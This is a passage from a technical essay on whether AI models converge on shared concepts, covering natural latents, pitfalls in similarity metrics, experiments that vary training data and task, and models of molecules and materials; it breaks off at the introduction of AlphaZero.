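The theorem assumes two agents who already make the same predictions, whether they got there by watching the same part of the world for long enough or by reading the same books. Two models trained on enough of the same text will agree closely about that text, even if it is fiction. For example, any natural latent over the sheep text would translate between two models trained on it, regardless of what real sheep looked like.

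Zodiac signs show how a concept can be natural in a body of text but predict little in the world. Suppose two astrologers use the same handbook to describe the same person, basing their descriptions entirely on the person's sign without naming it. If one calls the person intense and secretive, the other probably will too. The sign is a natural latent over the two descriptions because, once it is known, reading one description doesn't help predict the other, and because a reader who knows the handbook can work out the sign from either.

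If we replace the descriptions with records of how each person actually behaved at 20 and at 40, the sign fails both conditions, even though the people are the same. The two records have a lot in common because people's characters are fairly stable, but the sign explains almost none of what they share. Nobody could work out the sign from either record.

If the data determines convergence, models trained on human writing share the concepts of sheep, dragons and Scorpios because all three help to predict what people write. An instruction that mentions any of them will probably work, because people wrote the training text. But this success would not be evidence that the structure of the world leads learners to those concepts.

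If reality determines what models converge on, the same latent should appear in very different kinds of data. The DNA sequence of a tree species is a good candidate. Trees of one species carry nearly the same sequence even a continent apart, so a learner could recover it from any of them. Biologists had the concept of the species before they could read its full sequence. The sequence is natural over every forest where the species grows, unlike zodiac signs, which are natural over little besides horoscopes.

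If models converged only because they were built alike, that would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a model with a different architecture could make the same predictions using quite different concepts. The theorem would still hold, because it assumes nothing about how Alice and Bob work inside. Alice's natural latents would be functions of the other model's latents, but that model wouldn't use them as concepts of its own.

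A related theorem suggests a way to tell data and reality apart. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that if a latent stays natural over a mixture of probability distributions as the proportions change, it is also natural over each distribution separately. The paper uses the example of a weighted average of several models of share prices. If general market conditions remain a natural latent whatever the weights, every model must take market conditions into account. If one of the models output random prices, market conditions would stop being a natural latent as soon as that model's weight increased.

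The same reasoning could apply to training data. Suppose researchers mixed human text with raw sensor recordings and varied the proportions. A latent that stayed natural at every proportion would be natural in the recordings alone. Temperature should stay natural if the sensors could detect it, while zodiac signs would stop being natural as the share of horoscopes fell.

### A shepherd and a language model

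In alignment, one of the two agents is a person who sees the world, and the other may be a model trained only on text about it. The theorem requires both to make the same predictions about the same observables, so it guarantees nothing about a shepherd and a language model trained on the sheep text. The shepherd's observables are sheep, while the model's are sentences. Even if every sentence about colour is matched to a sheep, the shepherd predicts that 5% are black and the model predicts 61%. Their predictions would agree if observation were one-to-one, as Huh and colleagues assumed, but selective reporting prevents that.

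One way to restore the guarantee is to choose text as the common observable. The shepherd can read, and has some idea of what people write about sheep. To the extent that the shepherd and the model agree about what people write, they can translate the concepts that explain what two passages about sheep have in common. However, these are the concepts the shepherd uses when reading. The shepherd may use somewhat different ones in the field, and the theorem doesn't connect the two.

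Another way is to look for topics on which text and experience agree. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents can disagree about other observables as long as they agree about $X_1$ and $X_2$. The shepherd and the model may well agree that sheep have wool, eat grass and stay close to one another. Someone still has to find out which topics these are, and text alone doesn't reliably show what it omits. A model that also learns from photographs has more in common with the shepherd, though photographs also leave things out because photographers choose their subjects.

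### When the agents only nearly agree

Real agents never make exactly the same predictions. The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* reports that it doesn't tolerate small disagreements between agents. Two agents' distributions can be close by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while their natural latents contain very different information.

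Suppose one computer sends a file of a million random bits to another. Alice is almost certain that the received file is a perfect copy, but allows a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that it is unrelated random noise. Bob assigns the same two probabilities the other way round. Alice's natural latent is the entire content of the file, a million bits, while Bob's is empty because he expects the two files to have nothing in common. Yet the divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, since each gives a one-in-a-quadrillion chance to what the other expects. A longer file would widen the gap between the latents without changing the divergence, so no fixed multiple of the divergence can limit that gap.

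Fifty bits is small only relative to the size of the files, and in ordinary terms Alice and Bob disagree completely about what will happen. The example therefore shows that an overall score for predictive agreement can be high even when concepts differ greatly, but it doesn't show that every slight disagreement is dangerous.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies a similar problem for agents that act as well as observe. A transducer is a world model with hidden states. Given a sequence of actions, it assigns a probability to each possible sequence of observations. Cifuentes looks for a common transducer that all others with similar predictions can be mapped onto in a way that approximately preserves how their states change.

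Even some simple processes have several transducers that make identical predictions but can't all be mapped, even roughly, onto a common one. Linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose updates are matrix multiplications, have a stronger guarantee. If two processes are similar enough, the smallest linear transducer for one maps onto the smallest for the other, with an error at most proportional to the gap between their predictions. So similar predictions lead to similar world models if training favours small linear ones. Cifuentes considers linear transducers a natural fit for neural networks, which compute with vectors, but knows of no experiment that has found them inside modern models.

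Experiments have found signs of another kind, predictive transducers, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what past actions and observations provide. Cifuentes constructs pairs of processes whose predictions can be made arbitrarily close, yet the error in mapping the smallest predictive transducer of one onto that of the other never falls below one half. This is because the processes differ sharply after one unlikely sequence of events, which barely affects their overall agreement. The mapping works if the predictions for the two processes are similar after every possible history, however improbable. Training on similar data is unlikely to ensure this, because a model has the fewest examples of rare histories. Rare histories are also the cases in which developers would most like to know that an AI's concepts still match their own.

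### Whether concepts depend on senses and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a forum essay from 2024, argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds themselves are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, a person who has never come across a laptop won't have the concept of one, and a tarantula shown lectures on Bulgarian history won't learn what Bulgaria is. The essay argues that once the hypothesis allows for differences in senses, surroundings, abilities and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

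The case about goals is a small video game in which an agent moves a cursor around a grid of 36 pixels and can flip each pixel between black and white. One agent scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and another for a white border and a black centre. If both agents have to use short programs, the first will probably divide the grid into top and bottom, and the second into border and centre. They would then have different concepts even though they see the same grid through the same senses.

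Wentworth replied that the hypothesis doesn't assume agents have similar goals or constraints. Finding capable, general-purpose agents with different goals that failed to converge would be one of the clearest ways to disprove it. Agents don't need similar senses either, though those with very different senses would have to be more capable before they converged. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they built instruments and came to find both concepts useful. On Wentworth's view, each environment has a definite set of natural concepts. Limited agents use different parts of that set, and highly capable ones can use nearly all of it.

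This reply works well for the video game. Each round starts with random pixels, so no part of the grid gives any information about another, and a natural latent would have nothing to explain. Concepts can come only from the goals. In a world with more structure, even an odd goal may require the usual concepts. For example, an agent that cares only where one gas molecule will be in a minute can't usefully track that molecule, because collisions will erase almost everything the agent knew about it. The agent's best guide is still the gas's temperature, pressure and volume.

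Wentworth limits the hypothesis to agents that interact with mostly the same environment, and people and language models may not meet that condition if a language model's environment is text. In that case, a model's failure to converge on the concepts people use outside text wouldn't refute the hypothesis, but the hypothesis also wouldn't give developers much reassurance. The hypothesis also applies only to capable, general agents, which makes it harder to test with narrow systems, such as models trained on chess or chemistry.

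### Whether physics picks out the concepts

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent, but it isn't obvious that physics alone determines it. Thermodynamics relies on entropy, which depends on how many microscopic arrangements of a gas look the same on a large scale. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a physicist has to divide them into small cells before counting anything, a step called coarse-graining. The laws of motion don't determine the size of the cells. If observers can choose different cells, they might arrive at different concepts.

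For a fixed number of molecules, changing the size of the cells adds the same constant to every value of the entropy. This doesn't affect temperature, which depends on how fast entropy rises with energy.

The case is harder when observers can make different distinctions. Suppose someone removes the barrier between two isotopes of the same gas. A physicist who can't tell the isotopes apart will find no change in entropy, while one with a mass spectrometer will find an increase. Here the macroscopic description does depend on the observer. But the second physicist still uses the concept of temperature and has added another, the proportion of each isotope. This fits Wentworth's picture, in which better instruments reveal more of the natural concepts without replacing those already known.

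Temperature also has no single microscopic basis, but the theorem doesn't require one. In a simple gas, temperature corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but a box of light has a temperature and no molecules. The theorem requires only that the temperature can be calculated from each part of a system, and the calculation can be different for molecules and for light.

Whole theories are a more serious challenge, because physics describes different scales with different theories that don't fit together neatly. The mass of a system is the sum of the masses of its parts in Newton's theory, but generally not in Einstein's. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents let scientists form concepts that will survive a change of theory. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new one fully explains how those parts are related, the old natural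 latents are functions of the new ones. That seems right for planets and cannonballs, where the two theories make nearly the same predictions. But it leaves open whether the old concept is important in the new theory. An AI with much better physics might be able to express a human concept but have little reason to use it.

Even if physics does favour some concepts, AI models learn about it through human equipment. People decided what telescopes, medical scanners and thermometers should measure, often using theories they already held. Combining all their datasets would give a fuller record, but still only of what people chose to measure. This is a good reason to doubt that models trained on it show what any mind would learn. The record can still contain things nobody expected, because choosing what an instrument measures doesn't determine the results. In the 1960s, two radio astronomers tried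 to get rid of a persistent hiss in their antenna and found that it was radiation left over from the early universe.

### The view from Earth

Ramidi and Scharp raise a broader version of this worry. All the data researchers have compared comes from one planet, with its own gravity, light, atmosphere and living things. An intelligence from somewhere very different might arrange its concepts completely differently. Structure that appears in every human language, photograph and recording could still be specific to Earth.

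Their objection covers both physical local conditions, such as gravity and sunlight, and human ones, such as our bodies and cultures. Only the human ones are a problem for alignment. Any AI on Earth will have to deal with gravity and sunlight, whether or not it learns from people, so a concept that depends on them could still be reality-determined. It wouldn't matter to developers that the concept was useless on a distant planet. Human bodies and cultures are a problem because an AI trained on other data needn't share them.

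Ramidi and Scharp borrow an experiment from the philosopher John Locke that shows how much the meaning of an ordinary word can depend on the body. A person holds one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both in water at room temperature. The water feels cold to the hand that was in warm water and hot to the other. The temperature of the water is close to an ideal natural latent, but "hot", as people often use it, describes a relation between the water and a hand. A model trained on text will learn that usage, while one trained on thermometer readings may learn only the temperature.

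They propose several ways to find out which concepts reflect reality and which reflect the data. Researchers could build a virtual world whose underlying factors they know, generate pictures, sounds and descriptions from it, and check whether separately trained models recover those factors. They could also compare models trained on data from very different cultures, or compare human-centred models with recordings from other primates. A virtual world would give the most control, because its designers can change the world and the record of it independently. But it would contain only the structure they thought to include.

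### What a representation is about

Even if two models had perfectly matching representations of sheep, that wouldn't settle whether those representations are about sheep, pictures of sheep or sentences about sheep. *The Concept of Representation in ML* relates this to a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. A brain state that becomes active when a person sees a dog may also become active when the person sees a horse in bad light. Its causes also include the reflected light and the image on the retina. If the state is about whatever causes it, it seems to mean "dog or horse in bad light", so the person who took the horse for a dog made no mistake.

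Similarity measures can't solve this problem. If two models both mistake certain horses for dogs, their representations match on those horses too, and the shared error raises the similarity score just as a shared success would. The natural latent theorem has the same limitation. It can show that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but not what either latent is about.

One influential answer is that a representation is about whatever it has the function of tracking. The dog state is about dogs because its function is to respond to dogs, so its response to the horse is an error. In animals, evolution can supply such functions. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning can supply them too, once a system's successes and failures have stabilized how it uses a state. What a representation is about then depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. *The Concept of Representation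 in ML* therefore recommends tracing how the parts of a network use its representations to carry out a task, rather than only comparing the representations.

This answer makes the task important. A language model trained only to predict text succeeds when it gets the next word right. On a strict reading of the functional account, its representation of a sheep's colour would therefore be about what writers say, and 61% wouldn't be a mistake. That reading may be too strict, because some text depends on the true figure and a model can use one representation for several purposes. If developers then trained the same model to sort real sheep by colour, using a camera, its errors would depend on the animals' actual colours. There would then be a much stronger case that the representations it used for sorting were about sheep.

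## Experiments that vary the training data

The most direct way to test whether data determines convergence is to train networks on different data and check whether they still agree. The result depends on how the experimenter scores agreement, and in 2026 several research groups disagreed about how much agreement the usual scores really show.

### How much agreement there is to explain

Two models that assign every input an unrelated random vector should have a CKA of 0, but their score can be high. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so both models' similarity tables have large values where an input is compared with itself and values near zero everywhere else. This makes the tables look alike. On 1,024 inputs, the two models would score about 0.43 if each vector had 768 entries and about 0.80 if it had 4,096. The effect is smaller for real representations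 because they are less spread out than random vectors, but models whose vectors have more entries still tend to get higher scores by chance.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies this problem and another caused by depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the best of so many pairs will have a high similarity score even if all the agreement is due to chance. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so similarity could appear to grow with size even if the models haven't converged.

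The paper corrects the score by shuffling which captions go with which images, so that a photograph of a mountain might be paired with a caption about an orchestra, and recomputing the best-layer score many times. The score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the new zero. If that threshold were 0.30, a raw score of 0.37 would become $(0.37-0.30)/(1-0.30)=0.10$. The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models in the test that Huh and colleagues used. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85, because that score's chance level doesn't depend on width. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall layout.

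*From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October 2026, argues that the correction can remove a real trend. Some layers agree by chance much more than others. The shuffled comparison also uses its best-scoring pair of layers, which tends to be a pair with high chance agreement, even when the real match lies in layers with little. The correction then subtracts too much. Across three sizes of LLaMA-1, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, while in the Pythia family the correlation barely moved, from 0.93 to 0.89. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance instead of searching for the best one, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge in their overall layout.

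The neighbour trend has weaknesses too. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing vectors. Without clipping, the correlation between size and neighbour overlap in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models went from 0.84 to −0.92. The number of test images also matters. In the same paper, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384, but agreement rose from about 2 times the chance level to about 14 times. The larger test requires agreement on finer distinctions, because the ten nearest images out of 16,384 are much closer matches than the ten nearest out of 256. Scores stayed nearly constant when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images.

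In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) take a third position. For each model, they connected all the inputs with the shortest possible network of links, then compared which links two models shared. More capable models shared more links, even after correction, which suggests some convergence beyond small neighbourhoods. Agreement weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths. *From Plato to Aristotle* replies that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of this evidence repeats the neighbour score. All three papers find that trained models agree better than chance about which inputs are close to each other. This modest agreement is the result that most needs explaining.

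### What untrained models share

Shared design is the simplest candidate explanation for why models' representations are similar, and *Convergence Without Understanding* seems to support it. The paper compared 14 models on 800 reasoning problems and found higher CKA between untrained models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). Wide vectors can inflate CKA, but that can't fully explain the result, because neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and chance would give less than 0.01.

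But untrained models can agree without having any knowledge. A network with random weights tends to give similar vectors to prompts with similar wording or layout. The 800 problems came from four benchmarks with quite different formats, so two untrained models might agree only because both grouped the problems by benchmark.

On the paper's interpretation, models start out alike because they are built alike, and learning then makes them less similar. If so, a high raw score is not evidence of learned convergence until the similarity between the untrained versions is subtracted. But the result also counts against the view that design determines convergence, because the CKA score fell by nearly a third during training while the design stayed the same.

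Architecture can raise raw similarity scores a great deal, but it probably accounts for little of what models learn in common. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared the displacements between vectors, a measure that responds less to surface features, and found near-zero similarity among untrained models with the same architectures as the trained ones. A small informal test on LessWrong, *Exploring the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Beyond In-Distribution Data*, found that the pattern of agreement among trained vision models persisted on unusual photographs but not on randomly generated images. If architecture alone made models agree, they should have agreed on the random images too. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found that training data also had more influence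 than architecture in models of molecules and materials.

### Varying the examples and the task

To find out what does account for it, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks and controlled how much their training had in common. (The paper has also circulated under the title *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*.)

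In the data experiments, both networks in a pair learned the same task from equally large datasets. The researchers varied only the share of identical examples, from none to all. They used three types of network:

- ResNet-18 image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, which are collections of small labelled photographs
- a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them, trained on CIFAR-10
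- nanoGPT, a small language model, trained on Shakespeare or on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories

They trained ten pairs of image models and six pairs of text models for each setting, with different random seeds. They measured CKA on new data from the same source and on unfamiliar data, such as photographs of house numbers or text from Wikipedia. CKA rose with the share of common examples in nearly every case. The exceptions were some autoencoder results, perhaps because that network was too small to learn much.

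This is evidence that the particular examples matter. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a different kind of data, because even the pairs with no examples in common used data from the same source. Two halves of CIFAR-10 contain different photographs of the same ten categories, chosen and labelled in the same way. The effect of overlap should also shrink as datasets grow, since two very large samples from one source have almost identical statistics.

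Li and colleagues then varied the task, first by changing how many categories the two networks had in common. One network might learn cats and trucks, for example, and the other cats and ships. CKA generally rose with the number of shared categories, but it fell on familiar images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The researchers suggest that greater overlap spread the features over a wider range. This explanation is unconvincing because CKA ignores overall scale. The design also confounds task overlap with data overlap, because networks that share a category also share its photographs.

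To separate the two, they built a dataset called ColorShapeDigit800K, in which every image combines one of 8 shapes, one of 10 digits and one of 10 colours. Both networks always saw exactly the same images, and only the labels differed:

| Task overlap | Network 1 learns to name | Network 2 learns to name | Number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | shape | digit | 8 and 10 |
| Partial (one of three versions) | shape and digit | shape and colour | 80 and 80 |
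| Full | shape, digit and colour | shape, digit and colour | 800 and 800 |

CKA rose with task overlap, although the images never changed. Across all the experiments, Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA. It was 0.360 when they varied only the data, 0.566 when they varied only the task, and 0.747 when they varied both.

Mutual information measures how predictable an effect is, not how large, so these figures don't show that the task matters about one and a half times as much as the data. A tiny increase that occurred in every run would score higher than a large but erratic one. The task figure also comes from one type of network on one artificial dataset, while the data figure averages over photographs, stories and plays, which give noisier results.

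Still, the task result is a problem for the view that data alone determines the representation. If it did, identical images should have produced equally similar representations at every level of overlap, and they didn't. Counting labels as data would make the view fit this result but would also change its meaning, because the labels record what somebody wanted to know about the images. In language models, data and task are hard to separate because the text supplies both the input and the right answer, and Li and colleagues treat each body of text as a separate task. The distinction matters more after this initial training, when developers may train similar models for different work.

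The result is also hard to explain if reality alone determines what networks represent. Every image contains a shape, a digit and a colour, but a network trained only to name the shape has little need to represent the digit. Huh and colleagues would expect this, since they argue that models converge because they have to solve many tasks at once. The experiment can't test that argument properly, because as the tasks became more alike they also became more demanding, going from about 10 categories to 800. A control would need pairs of networks trained on equally demanding tasks that had nothing in common.

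The networks' size and design limit the result further. Li and colleagues compared only networks with the same architecture, to avoid another variable. Any similarity due to design is therefore present in every score, and the experiments don't show whether sharing data would have as much effect on the similarity between a transformer and a convolutional network. Small networks trained on a single narrow task are also likely to discard whatever the task doesn't require. A large model trained on much of the web might represent shapes, digits and colours whatever task its developers set, in which case the task would matter less. Li and colleagues draw no conclusions about models of that size.

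### Which features recur in 162 vision models

Studies of released models can include much larger networks, but they allow less control. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looked for the features that 162 vision models have in common. The researchers showed each model 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, computed its table of similarities, and broke the table down into 50 dimensions. Every photograph has a score of zero or more on each dimension. Photographs of food might score high on one dimension, for example, and photographs with a certain texture on another.

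Next they matched each model's dimensions with those of every other model and gave each dimension a universality score, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for a perfect match in every model. The highest score was 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model agree only at about 0.84, so the highest score was roughly two-thirds of a realistic maximum. People recruited online then tried to say what each dimension's highest-scoring photographs had in common. They found no pattern for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped photographs by the kind of thing they showed.

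Training data made surprisingly little difference to universality. Six models trained on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand categories of photographs, were on average about as universal as six similar models trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K. Seven versions of CLIP with the same architecture, trained on different collections from the web, had more similar universality scores than seven models picked at random. Architecture had no statistically significant effect among 64 models trained on ImageNet-1K. Size and accuracy did not predict universality either, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models converge as they get better.

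Three limitations weaken these null results. A comparison of twelve models can miss a sizeable effect. Universality measures how similar a model is to the group as a whole, so two models could have the same score while sharing different features with the others. The datasets also weren't very different, since all seven web collections consist of pictures that people had put online with text. Scores differed more when the data did. A model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while otherwise identical models trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106.

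The task mattered too. Mahner and colleagues compared 25 networks that had the same architecture and training images but different tasks, and found that those trained to classify objects or scenes were the most universal, while the one trained to remove noise from images was the least. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result for networks that learned from real photographs. Together, the comparisons suggest that developers can replace one broad collection of human photographs with another without much effect, but not with a narrow one.

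Mahner and colleagues suggest that the universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself. If so, animals that see the same world should have them too. The researchers compared the models with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognizing objects, made while the animals looked at the same pictures. Across the 162 models, those with more universal dimensions predicted the neural activity better (a correlation of 0.74). They also better predicted people's judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out (0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted people's choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

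The macaque result is some of the better evidence for the reality explanation, since macaques don't write captions or decide what to photograph. But their eyes and brains are much like ours, so the match could reflect a shared primate way of seeing. The test pictures also showed objects that people have found worth naming, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models were mostly built for tasks that people find useful. Another of their results fits the data explanation at least as well as the reality explanation. Other researchers had trained nine of the models further on human similarity judgements, and this made eight of them more universal, meaning more like the other models. Part of what the models have in common may therefore be a human way of sorting things.

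### The same data in a different order

Two networks with the same design, data and task can still end up with different representations. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixed examples of all ten digits, in the same order.

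In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their representations still differed. Mutlu's history score, which is 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, averaged 0.139 for these pairs, and the networks gave different answers for about 3% of the test images. The difference remained after more shared training, with a score of 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates in a longer run with five pairs. The difference also didn't depend on the networks having learned different digits at first. The score was 0.162 when both learned all ten digits throughout, but one began with upright images and the other with images turned on their side.

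The two networks encoded much the same information but arranged it differently. Mutlu froze them and trained a new classifier on each one's vectors. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, the new classifiers' accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other. A difference of 0.139 is also fairly small, since it corresponds to an average CKA of 0.86. Measuring how much of the difference comes from the order of training would require comparing pairs of networks that learned the digits in the same order but with the examples shuffled differently.

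Other work shows a more obvious difference between networks that perform equally well. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) trained networks to classify the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and restricted their final representation to two numbers, so that each category formed a cluster on a flat map. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. Both networks classified well because the task only requires the clusters to be separate. A two-number representation is very small, though, and in the paper's experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

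Such differences can persist even with unlimited data, as *From Plato to Aristotle* shows with a linear autoencoder, which uses only matrix multiplication to compress its inputs into vectors and reconstruct them. As noted earlier, a network can stretch its vectors in one layer and undo the stretch in the next, so runs with the same output can have different vectors. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs came close to matching on CKA, whatever the amount of data, and neither did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. The vectors still depended on each run's random starting point. Adding weight decay, a common setting that penalizes large weights, made the pairs agree reliably once they had a few thousand examples.

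So the design can determine whether shared data leads to shared representations, even if it doesn't supply their content. All these networks are tiny, and developers of large language models usually mix most of their text together instead of teaching it topic by topic. But they still train in stages, which differ between companies. Mutlu's result gives some reason to expect these differences to have lasting effects on the models.

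### Separate corpora, shared habits

The experiments so far changed which examples a network was trained on, or their order. A stronger test would use sources with nothing in common, but these are hard to find for large models. *Displacement Geometry* calls complete independence of training data "unattainable" at this scale. The language models it compares, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families, were trained on overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia articles. When researchers call such models independently trained, they usually mean that different teams built them with different methods, not that their training data was different.

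Image datasets are easier to keep separate. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a broad review of the field, cites work from 2015 in which networks learned similar representations from ImageNet and from Places-365. ImageNet mainly shows objects and Places mainly shows scenes, so shared photographs can't explain the similarity. According to the review, researchers don't fully know how far such similarity extends. The review also raises the possibility that, if trained networks mainly reflect the structure of their data, studying networks really means studying the data and whatever produced it.

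Experimenters could train one text model only on Japanese and another only on Portuguese, or one on books printed before 1900 and another on recent web pages. If the models agreed, the reason could not be shared documents or the quirks of a single language, but agreement wouldn't show that the models had converged on reality. Disagreement would be just as useful, because it would help identify concepts that belong to one culture or period.

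To see why, let $p(x)$ be how often something happens and $r(x)$ the chance that a writer mentions it when it does. Its frequency in a body of text is then proportional to $p(x)\,r(x)$. Two separate corpora describing the same world have frequencies proportional to

$$p(x)\,r_1(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(x)\,r_2(x)$$

If models trained on the two corpora agree about frequencies, the simplest explanation is that $r_1$ and $r_2$ have the same shape, meaning that both groups of writers have the same habits. Both groups could still report the world unevenly. If Portuguese writers favoured black sheep as strongly as the writers in the earlier example, a model trained only on their text would also converge on 61%.

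Speakers of different languages probably share such habits. English, French and Portuguese speakers all call a disreputable family member the black sheep, and the translated captions that Kamath and colleagues tried didn't make up for what English captions leave out.

Corpora are therefore more informative if their authors have different reasons for writing. A novelist mentions a sheep's colour when it is striking, while a breeder's register records it for every animal. Suppose a model trained on novels and a model trained on registers agreed on how many sheep are black. Shared reporting habits couldn't explain the agreement, and the novel-trained model would have had to correct for what novelists leave out. This method works only where some group has recorded what others omit. If nobody has recorded something, $r(x)$ is zero in every corpus, and comparing human corpora can't reveal that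 it is missing.

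## Models trained without human text or photographs

A model that learns from the positions of atoms, or from games it plays against itself, isn't affected by what writers tend to leave out. Such models provide the most direct test of the reality explanation, which predicts that they will still form similar representations and that these will include human concepts in subjects people understand well. People still choose the instruments and write the simulation software, so these models aren't fully independent of human choices, but their data is much further from human writing than a second collection of web pages would be.

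### Molecules, materials and proteins

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, published in December 2025, is the broadest study of this kind and compared 59 models. Some take a molecule as a string in a chemical notation such as SMILES, in which ethanol is "CCO". Others take the three-dimensional coordinates of the atoms, and most of these learned to predict a structure's energy and the forces on its atoms. The protein models take either a sequence of amino acids or a folded structure. The study also included a few general language models, which were trained on human text.

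They gave the models structures from several large collections and compared the vectors in the last hidden layer. Their main measure was a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. They also measured agreement over all pairs, how much information one representation contains about another, and how many independent numbers it takes to describe each representation.

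String models and 3D models represented small molecules similarly. Their similarity scores were lower than those for two models with the same type of input, but higher than the best scores between language and vision models in earlier work. A string records which atoms are bonded to which, not where they are. But the test molecules were all close to their lowest-energy shapes, which the bonds largely determine, so the two kinds of input contained nearly the same information. Scores between protein sequence models and protein structure models were almost twice as high as the best scores between string and 3D models for small molecules. Despite their different designs and training data, the models also used similar numbers of dimensions for the same set of inputs: about 5 for the small molecules and about 10 for a varied collection of inorganic materials.

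The better a model predicted the energies of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate model, Meta's UMA Medium. But the test structures came from OMat24, a dataset that UMA and many of the other models had trained on. Training on it would make a model both more accurate on the test and more similar to UMA. Still, the trend also appeared among different-sized versions of one model trained on the same data, so the shared dataset probably isn't the whole explanation.

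MACE-OFF predicted small-molecule energies well, but its representations only weakly resembled those of other accurate models. The researchers suggest that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry. But it was trained on small organic molecules, while most of the other 3D models were trained on crystals, so its training data could explain the difference just as well.

### Agreement from shared data and from shared ignorance

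The same study contains strong evidence that training data determines what models converge on. On familiar kinds of material, models that shared only their training data were more alike than models that shared only their architecture. For example, eSEN models trained on the OMat24 dataset were closer to EquiformerV2 models trained on the same data than to eSEN models trained on another dataset, MPTrj. Both datasets describe materials that obey the same physics, so the choice of dataset should have mattered much less if reality alone determined the representations.

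The researchers then tested the models on OMol25, a collection of much larger molecules, many of them in unstable shapes. Most of the 3D models had not trained on anything similar. Nearly all the models performed poorly, and their representations contained little information, most of it shared across models. The representations now grouped by architecture instead of by training dataset, so much of the agreement came from the models' design. Two models that encoded little about a large molecule except its size would agree closely, even though neither could distinguish a medicine from a poison.

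Architecture may matter on familiar structures too. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compared four models on crystals from the Materials Project, a public database. Two models of similar design, MACE and CHGNet, had a CKA above 0.8, but a transformer, ORB v2, scored below 0.4 with each of the other three. MACE and CHGNet also had similar training objectives and overlapping data, so their high score isn't due to design alone. The low scores are stronger evidence that architecture matters, because ORB v2 had also trained on MPTrj, the dataset used to train several MACE models.

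### The simulator as a common source

Almost all the 3D models of molecules and materials were trained on simulations that use density functional theory, an approximate way of calculating how electrons behave. Each calculation uses a formula to approximate the part of the electrons' interaction that nobody knows how to compute exactly. Most of the materials models were trained on data calculated with the same formula, PBE, published in 1996.

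PBE has systematic errors. For example, it tends to predict crystals that are slightly too large. A model that predicted PBE energies perfectly would reproduce those errors, and so would every other model trained on the same energies, much as models of the sheep text would all give 61%. The simulator is therefore a shared human source. It is a better one than the sheep text because physicists designed it to match nature and have checked it against many measurements, while the writers had no such aim.

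A shared simulator can't explain all the agreement. Most of the string models learned from databases of known molecules and used no simulated energies, yet they agreed with the 3D models. Protein sequences come from evolution, and laboratories have worked out many protein structures by experiment. The strong agreement between protein sequence and structure models is therefore the study's best evidence that models converge on reality, although some of those models had trained on both kinds of data.

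Researchers could isolate the simulator's influence by training models on the same structures with energies from different formulas, or from laboratory measurements where these exist. Anything these models had in common couldn't be a quirk of PBE. A few of the 59 models, including MACE-OFF, learned from other formulas, but their training structures also differed.

### Human concepts in a chess program

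AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, plays chess better than any person, and it learned without studying any human games. Its neural network estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, and its search procedure uses those estimates to look ahead. The network starts with random settings and improves by training on games the program plays against itself.

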